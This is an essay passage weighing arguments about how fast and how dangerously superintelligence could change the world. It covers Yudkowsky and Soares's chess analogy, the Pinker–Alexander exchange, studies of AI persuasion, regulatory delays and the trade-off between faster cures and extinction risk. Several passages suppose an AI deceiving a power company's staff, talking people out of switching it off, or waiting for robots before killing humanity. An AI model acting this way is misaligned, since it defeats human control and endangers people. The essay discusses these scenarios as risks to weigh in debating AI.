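Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain why they think an AI's physical disadvantages wouldn't protect us for long. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page from the online supplement to their book, they point out that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could give most people a rook and still beat them. The greater the difference in ability, the more pieces the better player can do without. They add that weaker players shouldn't expect to spot the flaws in Carlsen's play. On this view, failing to think of a way an AI could defeat us is poor evidence that none exists.

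But even Carlsen can't win with a lone king, because the rules of chess make it impossible to checkmate with one. We can know this without predicting any of his moves. Similarly, we can be confident that an AI won't get the results of a five-year observation this year, whatever its plan. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence has limits of this kind, and write that even aliens with millennia more science couldn't calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. So the chess example is convincing only if an AI would start with enough pieces, and AI companies already give their systems computers, money to spend and millions of people to talk to.

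The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that such arguments misunderstand intelligence. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can get some knowledge only through observation and experiment. Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect improvement to stop just short of human level. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and predicting political events.

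The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is strong evidence against the first half of Pinker's argument, but it doesn't affect the second half, the "nerd's fallacy" objection. That objection supports Pinker less than it would support someone who doubted that superintelligence would bring quick cures, because breaking into a power company's computers or deceiving its staff takes little new knowledge of nature.

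*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, reports that Pinker's November essay also argues that AI's dependence on people is a safeguard. People make the chips and generate the electricity, so an AI that killed them would soon stop working. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately exterminate humanity next year, but it holds only until robots can do the work, and the AI in *AI 2027* waits until they can. Dependence on people also doesn't protect against people who use AI to do harm, or against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

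### Could an AI talk institutions round?

The man at Teslo's dinner thought AI would be "hyperpersuasive". If so, it might persuade regulators and politicians to end the delays that hold up medicine.

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,000 Americans talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

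These results give little support to the claim made at the dinner. The participants had agreed to talk to a machine and could change their opinion without consequences, whereas an official who relaxes a rule may be blamed if patients die. Changing a law also requires agreement from many people, some of whom benefit from the current one, and both sides would have persuasive AI. Drug regulators ask for trials because they are supposed to be hard to persuade by argument alone.

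Institutions already act slowly even when there are good arguments for hurrying. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a key meeting on authorising Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the FDA has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. More than 1,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day, which was a very strong reason to hurry.

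AI could probably do more by providing evidence than by pleading. For example, an AI could have cheaply done much of the work that delayed the acceptance of bone density as a trial endpoint. Some of the delay would have remained, because companies would still have had to agree to share their data.

Anyone who predicts cures on the assumption that AI will be persuasive enough to remove safety rules should, to be consistent, also be more worried about AI. An AI that could talk the FDA out of requiring a trial could presumably talk a company's staff out of switching it off.

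### Speed, scale and direction

Williams, a philosopher who broadly shares the sceptics' doubts, thinks their arguments show less than many of them suppose. At most, the arguments show that superintelligence will arrive more slowly, be less powerful or transform the world more gradually than believers expect. The best ones aren't about the direction of change. Williams argues that because none of the arguments is conclusive, society has to take seriously the possibility that the believers are right.

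The "nerd's fallacy" objection fits this description. It doesn't imply that more intelligence would leave science worse off or that AI will stop improving. Sceptics also have a poor record of predicting AI's abilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so that forecast provides little evidence about whether forecasts for medicine are too cautious.

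Agreement about the direction doesn't settle much, though, because forecasts that share a direction can differ greatly in size. A government could largely ignore the 4% of additional output by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, but it would need to prepare urgently for a century of progress in a decade. Speed also affects whether people make good decisions. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that the participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

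Williams's point matters most for disasters that need to happen only once. If such a disaster requires only existing software, it makes little difference that new aircraft and medicines will take decades.

### Cures as a reason to hurry

People who want to build superintelligence quickly often point to the patients who will die waiting for it. Slow trials don't refute this argument. Suppose a superintelligence arrives in 2030 and immediately designs a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If trials take eight years, the cure arrives in 2038. If the superintelligence arrives a year later, so does the cure, and another 100,000 people die. The delay would be harmless if hospitals already had more drugs than they could test and the AI's drugs were no better, but a much better drug would presumably be tested first.

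The objection does show that there are other ways to save the same people. Cutting the trials from eight years to six would bring the cure forward as much as building the superintelligence two years sooner. Shorter trials would also get drugs designed by people to patients sooner, and they wouldn't increase the risk from AI.

The objection also reduces the risk worth taking for speed. Suppose that getting superintelligence a year earlier would save ten million lives in total, but rushing would increase the chance that it kills all eight billion people. If we count only people alive today, rushing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a 1 in 800 chance of extinction. If bottlenecks cut the number of lives saved to one million, the limit falls to 1 in 8,000. Bottlenecks might reduce the danger too, but by less if it came from software or persuasion.

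Amodei, who made the best-known promise of cures, has not concluded that AI companies should go as fast as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). A six-week delay would postpone a future cure that depends on that model by about six weeks, while clinical development currently takes ten years.
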